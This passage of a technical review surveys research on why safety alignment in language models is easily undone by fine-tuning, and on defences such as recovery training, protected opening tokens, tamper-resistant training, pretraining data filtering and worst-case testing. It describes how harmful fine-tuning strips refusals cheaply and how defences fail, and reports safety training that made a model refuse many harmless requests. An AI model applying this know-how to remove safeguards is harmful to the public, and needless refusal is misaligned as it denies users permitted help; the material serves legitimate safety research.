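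To test resistance, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned three Llama models on each of three datasets and saved three successive versions of each. They then trained later versions on replies from earlier ones, and vice versa. Training loss was lower when going back to an earlier version in all 27 comparisons, though some gaps were tiny (0.1719 against 0.1721). But training loss depends on how predictable the target replies are as well as on how much the model has to change. All the versions compared were also fine-tuned, so none of the comparisons measured a return to the base model.

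The rebound experiment is the most relevant to premise 3. Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B were trained on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe conversation, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models that had seen more safe examples started out safer, but their safety scores fell faster after a small amount of unsafe training, and they ended up less safe than the others. The scores then levelled off. A parallel experiment with positive and negative film reviews showed the same pattern.

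A model that falls faster at first isn't necessarily easier to reverse. Suppose each step of training closes a tenth of the remaining gap between a tuned model and its base. A model that starts twice as far away then falls twice as fast at first, but it needs about seven more steps to reach any given level. The reversal in the order of the models is more surprising, because this simple picture can't produce it.

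The initial fall was also faster in larger Qwen models (from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters) and in versions of TinyLlama pretrained on more tokens (2, 2.5 and 3 trillion). Ji and colleagues attribute this to a stronger tendency to revert to pretrained behaviour. But larger and more heavily pretrained models may simply learn everything faster, including unsafe behaviour.

### Whether heavier alignment rebounds faster

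Later experiments have not confirmed that more alignment leads to a faster rebound. In *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) briefly trained base models to follow instructions, gave them safety training of varying lengths, and then trained them in the opposite direction. The models returned quickly to their starting level however long the safety training had lasted. Models trained to misbehave also recovered after a few steps on harmless data.

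Huang and colleagues explain this with a formula for how fast a model's aligned behaviour changes during SFT. In its simplest form, for replies of a single token:

change in p ∝ p(1 − p) · [ D − p·N₊ + (1 − p)·N₋ ]

Here p is the probability of an aligned reply, and D is the push from the training data, which is positive if the data favour aligned replies. N₊ measures how concentrated the model's aligned replies are. To calculate it, scale the probabilities of those replies to add up to one, then sum their squares. It equals 1 if the model always refuses in the same words and 0.1 if it gives ten different refusals with equal probability. N₋ is the same quantity for the other replies.

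They call the N terms the rebound force. For a well-aligned model, this force points back towards less aligned behaviour, and it is stronger if the model always refuses in the same words. Its formula has no term for the amount of pretraining data, so on this account a model can rebound without any pull from pretraining. If N₊ and N₋ are equal, the rebound is fastest at p = 0.79 and about a hundred times slower at p = 0.999, so it doesn't grow steadily with alignment.

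They tested the effect of narrowness by aligning models on four datasets, ranging from a single fixed refusal to refusals in many styles. Starting from the same safety rate, models aligned on narrower datasets lost their safety faster, even when the later training was unrelated to safety. This agrees with the formula, but they did not measure the forces, which would be intractable at this scale.

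They also found that the first safety training had a lasting effect. When they repeated safety training on models whose safety scores had returned to about the starting level, the models that had trained longer the first time learned faster. So two models with the same safety score can need different amounts of training to reach the same goal. The researchers did not measure KL divergence, so the models' output distributions may have differed in ways the score did not capture.

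*When Safety Routing Breaks* varied the amount of alignment more directly. The researchers gave some copies of two tuned models extra safety training on 256 or 10,000 examples. None of these copies gave harmful replies on the test. The researchers then trained every version on 100 harmless examples from one of two datasets and measured the rate of harmful replies.

| Model and harmless dataset | No extra safety training | 256 safety examples | 10,000 safety examples |
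|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, first dataset | 75.4% | 85.7% | 59.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, second dataset | 66.9% | 71.0% | 64.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, first dataset | 63.6% | 72.4% | 67.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, second dataset | 73.6% | 79.6% | 67.8% |

The models with 10,000 safety examples lost less than those with 256 in all four rows, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that deeper alignment rebounds faster. But a little extra safety training was worse than none in all four rows, so the results don't fit a simple rule that more alignment is harder to undo. Both this result and that of Ji and colleagues could be correct, because they trained on openly unsafe data and followed the whole decline, while this experiment used harmless data and a fixed number of examples.

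### Measuring KL in both directions of travel

If fine-tuning moves a model back toward its base, its KL divergence from the base should fall as its refusals disappear. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing this in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*. They fine-tuned two aligned models on 3,000 harmless examples, chosen either at random or by the size of the gradient each produced, and measured the KL divergence from both the pretrained model and the aligned one.

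| Model | Gradient of examples | KL from pretrained | KL from aligned | Harmful replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | Large | 0.14 | 0.25 | 18.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Random mix | 0.15 | 0.23 | 12.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Moderate | 0.18 | 0.17 | 5.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Large | 0.51 | 0.14 | 15.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Random mix | 0.55 | 0.11 | 9.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Moderate | 0.68 | 0.06 | 4.9% |

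Within each family, the versions that ended nearer the pretrained model gave more harmful replies, as elasticity predicts. Bach and colleagues also compared the gradients with the direction in weight space from the aligned model back to the pretrained one. Among the weights that alignment had changed most, large gradients pointed slightly more in that direction, but only in the last layer.

Comparing the model families gives less support to closeness as an explanation. After training on the large-gradient examples, the Llama model was more than three times as far from its pretrained version as the Qwen model was from its own, yet the two gave harmful replies at similar rates. The Qwen model gave harmful replies to fewer than one in five requests, even though it was nearer to its pretrained version than to its aligned one.

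The table also omits the divergence between the aligned and pretrained models before fine-tuning, so it shows which versions ended up nearer to the base but not how far any of them had moved towards it. Answer length could also explain why some ended up nearer. Many of the large-gradient examples had very short answers, unlike the wordy replies of a tuned model, and training on them could bring a model's style closer to its base's regardless of any change in its refusals.

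### Harmless training that curves into safety

Elasticity concerns data, whereas *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) explains the loss of refusals by the geometry of the weights. Its starting puzzle is that training on mathematics problems can weaken refusals, even though safety seems to depend on a small number of directions in weight space. A random change to a very large network should almost entirely miss those directions. In a network with 8 billion weights and 1,000 sensitive directions, on average only one part in 8 million of the change's squared length would lie along them.

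To say which directions are sensitive, they use the Fisher information matrix F, which describes how strongly the model's outputs respond to small changes in its weights. For a small change Δθ:

KL(aligned || altered) ≈ ½ · Δθᵀ F Δθ

This relates how far the weights move to how much the outputs change. Moving the weights by 0.01 in a direction where F is 10,000 produces a KL divergence of 0.5 nats, while moving them equally far in a direction where F is 1 produces 0.00005 nats. They measure this divergence on safety-relevant prompts and assume the aligned model already behaves ideally on them, so any divergence counts as damage.

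Their explanation of how harmless training reaches the sensitive directions has three steps:

1. At the start, the gradient g of the harmless task is almost at right angles to the sensitive directions, so the first updates do hardly any damage.
2. The gradient changes as the model moves. After training for a time t, the displacement is approximately −t·g + (t²/2)·H·g, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the task's loss. The second term can point into the sensitive directions even if the first does not.
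3. The displacement in those directions then grows with t², and the damage grows with the square of the displacement, so the damage grows with t⁴.

Doubling the training time would therefore multiply the damage by 16, which could explain why refusals sometimes seem to collapse suddenly. Springer and colleagues conclude that the damage is inevitable when their conditions hold. But one of those conditions is that H·g points into the sensitive directions, which is most of what they need to explain. The t⁴ law is also only a lower bound for early training. If the initial gradient is not exactly at right angles to those directions, the bound gives no information until the second term outgrows what is left of the first.

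Their experiments support the existence of sensitive directions better than they support the curving path. A few directions dominated F in the models they tested. They then fine-tuned Qwen3 1.7B and Llama 3.2 3B on seven datasets, had an AI judge rate harmfulness from 1 to 5, and measured each finished update's overlap with the sensitive directions. When all the weights were trainable, the overlap was generally higher for the datasets that did more damage, with one exception. But a path that headed straight for the sensitive directions would have the same overlap as one that curved into them. They did not measure the curvature term because it requires too much computation.

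The overlap did not clearly predict damage with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters. Some LoRA runs did no damage. The Llama model scored 1.11 before fine-tuning and 1.10 after LoRA training on 100 mathematics problems, compared with 1.38 when all its weights were trainable.

This explanation depends on how sharply the aligned model's behaviour changes around its current weights, not on the base model. The damage need not move the model back toward its base. If the explanation is correct, a model could be far from its base and still lose its refusals quickly. The explanation applies only to training on unrelated tasks. Openly harmful training moves the weights directly in the sensitive directions from the first step.

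### Disrupted routing

*When Safety Routing Breaks* proposes that a tuned model detects harmful requests internally, and that alignment trains its later layers to link that detection to a refusal. Fine-tuning on harmless data disrupts the link but leaves the detection intact.

The researchers estimated the Fisher matrix for refusals and for science questions. One direction accounted for 49% of the measured sensitivity for refusals and 27% for science questions. Alignment reduced the peak sensitivity for refusals by a factor of about 100 in most layers. Fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples then raised that peak 11.2-fold in one part of the final layer, while the peak for science questions rose 1.2-fold.

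In both geometric accounts, safety depends on a few directions. But Springer and colleagues place aligned models in a region of sharp curvature, whereas this study found that alignment made the region flatter. The flattening may just reflect confidence, since tokens that already have high probability produce small gradients, and the Fisher matrix depends on the squares of those gradients. Raising a refusal token's probability from 0.5 to 0.95 would alone reduce the measured sensitivity a hundredfold.

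More direct evidence comes from the model's internal states. The researchers converted the state after each layer into token scores, as if that layer were the last. In the aligned model, refusal words overtook compliant ones in the late layers. After harmless fine-tuning, the scores of refusal words still rose, but those of compliant words rose earlier and higher. So the tendency to refuse remained, but a stronger tendency to comply outweighed it.

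The researchers also copied the final-layer state from the aligned model into the fine-tuned one, which restored 96.9% of the aligned model's preference for refusing. They take this as evidence that the final layer is the main cause of the change. But a model calculates its next-token probabilities directly from that state, so copying it should restore nearly all of the preference, whichever layers the fine-tuning damaged.

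Restoring refusals also took very little data. Ten safety examples brought the rate of harmful replies back to 0% after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, and 50 were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000. Starting the reply with an apology reduced the rate from 85.7% to 34.9% in the Llama model trained on 256 safety examples, and from 59.6% to 2.1% in the one trained on 10,000. The researchers conclude that the knowledge behind refusals survives fine-tuning. But base models can also continue safely from a refusal opening, so some of that knowledge may come from pretraining. The researchers studied models of 7 and 8 billion parameters aligned with SFT or DPO, so RLHF could produce a different pattern.

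### Bypassed or erased

If alignment leaves the mechanisms for the old behaviour in place, the tuned model is more like the verse model than like the model without chemistry. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) found such a case in GPT-2 medium, a small model from 2019. Training it with DPO to be less toxic lowered its average toxicity score on a set of provocative prompts from 0.453 to 0.208.

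In each layer of the network, thousands of units can add a fixed vector to the model's internal state. Lee and colleagues identified units whose vectors promote insults and obscenities. DPO hardly changed these units, and every set of parameters had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original, where 1 means the direction is unchanged. Instead, many tiny changes in earlier layers together shifted the internal state so that it activated the toxic units less often, which bypassed the old behaviour without erasing it.

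To check this, Lee and colleagues made seven of the network's roughly 98,000 units easier to activate. Toxicity rose back to 0.458, slightly above its original level, but the edit did not return the model to its base. DPO had also raised the model's perplexity on Wikipedia text from 21.7 to 23.3 (lower means better prediction), and it stayed at 23.3 after the edit.

*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) re-examined the explanation in several models and found that the lower activity of toxic units accounted for only 2.5% to 24% of the fall in toxicity, depending on the model. So most of the effect comes from elsewhere in the network. This corrects the account of how DPO works, but it doesn't show that DPO erased the old behaviour.

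Lee and colleagues conjecture that the KL term in alignment training keeps the changes small and spreads them over all the layers. They contrast their result with that of Jain and colleagues (2023), who found that models fine-tuned on synthetic tasks learned "wrappers", localised changes in late layers on top of otherwise intact abilities. Ordinary fine-tuning has no KL term, which might explain the difference. If the conjecture is right, closeness does matter, because the pressure to stay close leaves the old behaviour in place.

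The KL penalty may not be what makes alignment easy to reverse. It penalises changes in the output probabilities, not in the weights, so it doesn't directly stop a few weights from changing a lot. *RL's Razor* showed that models trained by reinforcement learning without a KL penalty can also stay close to their starting point. Jain and colleagues found that abilities remained intact after training without a KL term, so the old behaviour can survive without it.

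Work from 2025 and 2026 gives more support to the view that alignment changes the late layers. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* showed that a base model given only a new output layer can match the chat model's safety on the paper's tests. In the 2026 studies, the sensitivity of refusals rose most in the final layer, and the pull towards the pretrained weights appeared only there. But ordinary alignment training may not produce refusals in the output layer, even though a new output layer can produce them. None of these studies compared the same training with and without a KL term.

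### An experiment that could decide

To choose between these explanations, researchers would have to measure both KL divergence and the training needed for reversal on the same models, at different strengths of alignment. They could make a series of models from one base model, each with more safety training than the last. For each model, they would measure the weight distance from the base and the KL divergence in both directions, with separate KL measurements for harmful and ordinary prompts. They would then give every model the same further training and record how many steps each took to reach a fixed rate of harmful replies, and how its KL divergence from the base changed during that training.

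A second series should keep the refusals the same and vary only the tone and layout of replies. If closeness in general explains the ease of reversal, refusals should be harder to remove from a model with a more distinctive style, because that model is further from its base.

| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Closeness | Models further from their base take more steps to reverse, even if they differ only in style |
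| Elasticity | More heavily aligned models return faster at first, and their KL from the base falls as they do |
| Curving path | Harmless training does damage in proportion to its overlap with sensitive directions, whatever the distance from the base |
| Disrupted routing | Refusals disappear while the internal refusal signal survives, and a few examples restore them |

Several of these explanations could be true together. For example, a curving path might disturb a route in the network, and both could occur in a model that is also moving towards its base.

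No published study appears to have run the whole experiment. Ji and colleagues varied the amount of alignment and tracked behaviour, as did Huang and colleagues, but neither group reported the KL divergence between each model and its base. *When Safety Routing Breaks* varied the number of safety examples, also without measuring KL. Bach and colleagues measured KL from both the pretrained and the aligned model but did not vary the strength of alignment. The distances would be easy to measure with the published versions of Olmo 3, but their training stages differ in method as well as in strength. Researchers would still have to train a series of models that differ only in strength of alignment. Models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, the size most of these studies used, would be large enough for a first test.

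## Whether alignment can be made harder to reverse

More safety training does not reliably make refusals last longer, so researchers have also tried changing which parts of a reply the training affects. Qi and colleagues found that refusals in Llama 2 7B Chat depend mostly on the first few words. They tested two remedies: training the model to return to refusing after a harmful start, and limiting how much later fine-tuning can change the first few words.

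### Learning to recover

Ordinary safety data contain almost no replies that begin to comply and then refuse, so Qi and colleagues constructed 256 training examples, each with a harmful request, a harmful answer and a refusal. Half the time they trained the model to refuse straight away, and otherwise to refuse after the first 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer, which makes the reply read like two texts pasted together. They also included harmless instructions with the model's own earlier answers, to keep the rest of its behaviour the same.

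Meta had not published its alignment pipeline, so the researchers applied this training to the finished chat model. As intended, the training raised the KL divergence from the base model on the later tokens of harmful answers. It also lowered the rate of harmful replies in several tests.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reply already begins with 5 tokens of a harmful answer | 42.1% | 2.8% |
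| Reply already begins with 40 tokens of a harmful answer | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Request includes text optimised by a computer search | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Attacker varies the sampling settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The gains were largest on the tests that most resemble the new training and smallest for computer-optimised text, which still worked about half as often as before.

In a harder test, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned both models further. The new model lost less of its safety than the original when the data was harmless. It was still vulnerable to harmful data, although in several cases it gave harmful replies less often than the original.

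### Protecting the opening words

The second remedy changes the fine-tuning objective. At each position, it multiplies the usual gradient by a weight:

weight = 2 · σ( β · ln[ π_aligned(token) / π(token) ] )

Here π is the model during fine-tuning, π_aligned is the model before fine-tuning, and σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). At first the two models are identical, so the weight is 1 and training proceeds as usual. As fine-tuning makes a token more likely, its weight falls towards zero, and it falls faster when the constant β is larger. Qi and colleagues set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. When a token has become 20 times as likely as it was before fine-tuning, its weight is 0.37 at the first position, 0.005 at the next four and 0.85 after that. The model can therefore learn new content while its opening words stay almost the same.

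The table shows the results for Llama 2 7B Chat.

| Fine-tuning data | Harmful replies, usual objective | Harmful replies, new objective | Task score, usual | Task score, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9% | 4.6% | – | – |
| Harmful examples with a hidden cue, tested with the cue | 90.9% | 10.9% | – | – |
| Summarising conversations | 23.4% | 3.2% | 51.7 | 50.1 |
| Writing database queries | 15.4% | 3.2% | 99.1 | 98.5 |
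| School mathematics | 3.3% | 2.0% | 41.7 | 37.4 |

The Llama model learned somewhat less mathematics under the new objective, but Gemma 7B learned as much as before (63.6 against 63.3).

This experiment is stronger evidence for shallow alignment than a comparison of KL divergences, because it intervenes directly on the opening words. Limiting change mainly at the five opening positions preserved most refusals, even though the training data pushed the rest of the reply towards harmful answers. The later text may well have become more harmful. If so, these refusals depend on their opening words even more than before.

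The remedy works only if the developer runs the fine-tuning. A company that sells fine-tuning as a service can choose the training objective, but anyone who has downloaded the weights can use the ordinary one. In their benchmark of tamper resistance, Hossain and colleagues concentrate on defences that the developer of an open-weight model builds in before release, because defences that act during or after fine-tuning require control over it.

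### Changing the later words

Two methods from 2026 are designed to make alignment training change the model more deeply. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) order the DPO preference pairs by difficulty. A pair counts as easy if the starting model's answer is closer to the safe reply than to the unsafe one. Training has three stages, and each later stage uses the model from the previous stage as its reference. DPO discourages the model from moving far from its reference, so replacing the reference twice lets the model move further in total.

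They began with versions of Llama 3 8B, Qwen3 8B and Yi 1.5 9B that lacked their original refusals. After training, they took 200 unsafe replies and measured how strongly the trained model suppressed each token:

suppression = ln[ π_start(token) / π_trained(token) ]

Over positions 20 to 100, suppression averaged 3.3 nats after ordinary DPO and 9.0 after the new method. A typical token in those replies therefore became about 27 times less likely under ordinary DPO and about 8,000 times under the new method. These figures are not KL divergences, because the trained model did not write the replies. They also measure distance from a model without refusals rather than from a base model.

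The average success rate of five attacks fell from 37.4% with ordinary DPO to 20.9% with the new method. When a reply already had a harmful opening, harmful replies fell from 60.0% to 23.5% for Qwen but only from 41.6% to 29.1% for Llama. A model can therefore still write harmful texts even if it is extremely unlikely to write a particular one.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, trained reasoning models with reinforcement learning. They rewarded the model for recognising harmful intent as it reasoned, keeping both the reasoning and the answer free of harmful content, making the two agree, and giving useful advice when it refused. They measured KL(tuned || start) at each position and found that it stayed high throughout the response on safety prompts but low on general prompts.

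Deep safety training should produce that pattern, but the pattern does not prove that the training was deep, because much of the divergence on harmful requests can be irrelevant to safety, as in *EOPSA*. The behavioural results are more convincing. A 7-billion-parameter model's average safety score rose from 44.0 to 92.8 out of 100. In a separate test of three prompt-based attacks, the trained model resisted an average of 97% of attempts.

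The attacks in both papers act on the prompt or the start of the reply, so they don't show how long the deeper change would survive further training. It might not last long, because supervised fine-tuning pushes hardest on the least likely tokens. Harmful examples would therefore push hard at every position where the model had suppressed the text, not just at the opening. But the model's probabilities would also have to change more at those positions, so finding out whether reversal would take more steps requires an experiment. The closest evidence is from the recovery-trained Llama model, whose alignment harmful fine-tuning could still undo.

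### Training against simulated tampering

A developer can also prepare a model for further training by simulating it. In each round, a simulated attacker fine-tunes a copy of the model, and the developer then updates the original so that the same attack would do less damage. The aim is to find weights θ that minimise:

harm after attack(θ) + λ · loss of ordinary ability(θ)

The constant λ sets how much ordinary ability counts in the objective. Ordinary safety training requires the model to be safe only at its current weights, while this objective also requires it to be safe at the weights an attacker would reach from there.

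*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced TAR, the best-known method of this kind. The attacks TAR simulates are mostly supervised fine-tuning, so it may not prepare a model for other kinds of tampering, and simulating them takes a lot of compute for large models. When TAR kept a restricted ability low after an attack, the model's other abilities were also low. Such a model might be useless to an attacker, which would serve the developer's purpose, but a legitimate customer whose data happened to include some restricted material could also end up with a poor model.

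Such defences have done worse in independent tests than in the papers that propose them. Hossain and colleagues take this point from a review by Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. According to the review, a few dozen steps of harmful fine-tuning are enough to undo the effects of leading safety training and unlearning methods.

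The gap between the thousands of steps that papers claim and the several hundred that outside testers found is partly due to a difference in units. Hossain and colleagues give both figures in steps, but the review gives the claims in examples and the outside results in steps. Each step usually processes a batch of examples, so at 16 examples per step, 10,000 examples take only 625 steps, not far from several hundred.

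The rest of the gap probably reflects how people test defences. Casper and colleagues point out that a safeguard may withstand one kind of tampering but fail against another, and that the attacker's data and training settings make a large difference. Similarly, when Hossain and colleagues searched for damaging settings, most defences barely lowered the scores. A developer who tests a defence against a few fixed attacks can easily miss the one that defeats it.

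Even if reversing alignment does take thousands of training steps, that may offer little protection. Casper and colleagues estimate that thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. They say it is unclear how much the difficulty of getting suitable training data would hinder attackers.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of pretraining

The methods described so far are meant to stop a model from using knowledge it already has. If a developer instead filters dangerous material out of the pretraining data, the model has little of that knowledge to recover, even if someone removes its refusals or perfectly restores the base model. Someone would have to teach it the missing subject, as with the imagined model without organic chemistry in the previous section, however small its average KL divergence from an ordinary model.

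In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained several models of 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. For some of the models, they removed documents related to biological threats from the training data. The strictest filter dropped every document flagged by a list of key terms, about 8% of the documents in the main phase of pretraining. A milder version used a classifier in the final phase to keep flagged documents that were harmless. Filtering took less than 1% as much compute as training.

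They tested the models on harmless biology questions that serve as a proxy for dangerous expertise. Many were easy to guess, since always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. They dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. On a second version of the test, which never shows the model the options together, the models trained on filtered data did no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not decline overall.

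O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on related biology papers for up to 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with the best defences added after pretraining. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text left the filtered models' biology scores unchanged but quickly defeated circuit breaking, a defence that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material.

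This is much stronger resistance than any refusal has shown, but the attack was still small compared with pretraining. It used about 0.06% as many tokens and took 17 hours on two data-centre GPUs. A well-funded group could run a much larger attack.

Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information that someone gives it. When O'Brien and colleagues supplied a passage containing the answer, the filtered models answered well. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood both fine-tuning and a supplied passage at once. They note that someone who can find the right passage could also read it without a model, so the model may add little in such cases.

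The review by Casper and colleagues suggests that filtering pretraining data can give lasting protection when it removes an entire scientific or engineering field. Filtering out toxic text or some narrow scientific topics has not given lasting protection, and neither has choosing pretraining data to instil refusals. *Alignment Pretraining* supports the view that pretraining data does not lastingly protect a model's behaviour, because all four of its models became misaligned after narrow fine-tuning, regardless of their pretraining data. Cybersecurity is difficult to filter because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. It is also unclear whether larger models, which learn more from each example, need stricter filtering. The review's first two authors also led *Deep Ignorance*, so the review's favourable view of filtering is not independent confirmation of that paper's findings.

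Filtering dangerous material out of a model's training data reduces the harmful knowledge it can reveal if its refusals are removed. It does not make the refusals harder to remove, and a filtered model may still lose them in a few training steps, like any other model.

### Testing the worst case before release

A developer that expects others to remove a model's refusals can measure what the model could do without them. OpenAI did this before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained the larger version, gpt-oss-120b, to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They assumed a skilled attacker who could spend millions of dollars on compute and collect specialist data, but could not build such a model from scratch.

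The refusals were easy to remove. A round of reinforcement learning that rewarded compliance brought the refusal rate on unsafe requests close to zero without lowering the model's score on a difficult science test. Further training raised its scores on many biology tests, partly because the model no longer refused and partly because it had become more capable.

The team compared the altered gpt-oss with OpenAI's o3, a closed model that the company had placed below its "High" risk threshold. In biology, a model reaches that threshold if it can give meaningful help to novices who want to create known threats. The altered model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and scored lower on the other three. On tests by the non-profit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with web browsing. It did worse than o3 in cybersecurity.

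According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisory group concluded that the altered model had not reached the High threshold in either area. METR (2025), an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method but did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights.

Wallace and colleagues judged that gpt-oss added little to the biological risk from existing open-weight models. They had not given the rival models the same training, so they probably underestimated what those models could do and overestimated the risk gpt-oss added, which strengthens their conclusion. However, comparing each release with its predecessors can let the total risk build up through increases that each look small.

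The study also gives a less favourable result for data filtering. OpenAI had roughly halved the text from several biology datasets in gpt-oss's pretraining. With its refusals removed, gpt-oss still did about as well on biology as its general ability would suggest, judging by a comparison with o4-mini, which had no such reduction. Half of a large body of text may be enough to learn a subject from, so this result doesn't contradict *Deep Ignorance*, which removed nearly all the relevant documents it could find.

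OpenAI's case for release therefore depended on the model's limited capability, not on lasting refusals. Developers have to make such a case again for each more capable model. Only a year later, the open-weight GLM-5.3 outscored leading closed models on one cybersecurity test. Casper and colleagues know of no other leading open-weight model whose developer has reported running harmful fine-tuning tests before release.

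### The cost in lost ability

*RL's Razor* found that moving a model further from its starting point tends to make it forget more. How much it loses also depends heavily on where the movement occurs. TAR cut one Llama model's score on a broad knowledge test by more than half. The recovery training by Qi and colleagues mainly changed what the model does after a harmful start, and the share of its answers that a judge preferred to those of an older OpenAI model fell only slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%.

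Sun and colleagues try to control the cost at each training step. They calculate one gradient for safety, g_s, and another for reasoning, g_r. If the two conflict, meaning that their inner product is negative, they remove the conflicting part of the safety gradient:

corrected g_s = g_s − [ (g_s · g_r) / |g_r|² ] · g_r

For example, if g_r is (0, 1) and g_s is (3, −1), the corrected safety gradient is (3, 0), which keeps 95% of its original length. If g_s is (1, −3), the corrected gradient is (1, 0), which keeps only 32%. Protecting reasoning can therefore slow safety training considerably when the two conflict strongly. To limit this slowdown, the method gives priority to reasoning examples that conflict less with safety.

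To a first approximation, the corrected step cannot harm performance on the reasoning data, though larger steps can still reduce it somewhat. The guarantee doesn't cover other abilities. The 7-billion-parameter model's average score on mathematics, coding and general knowledge fell only from 65.5 to 64.8. On one set of mathematics problems, it scored 93.1 with the correction and 90.6 without it.

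The larger side effect was that the model refused more harmless requests. On three sets of harmless questions, many of which resemble dangerous ones, the starting model refused an average of 4.7%. After safety training, it refused 47.7%. Adding harmless examples to the training reduced this to 22.3% but slightly lowered safety scores. The average KL divergence on general prompts can easily be low despite this kind of loss.
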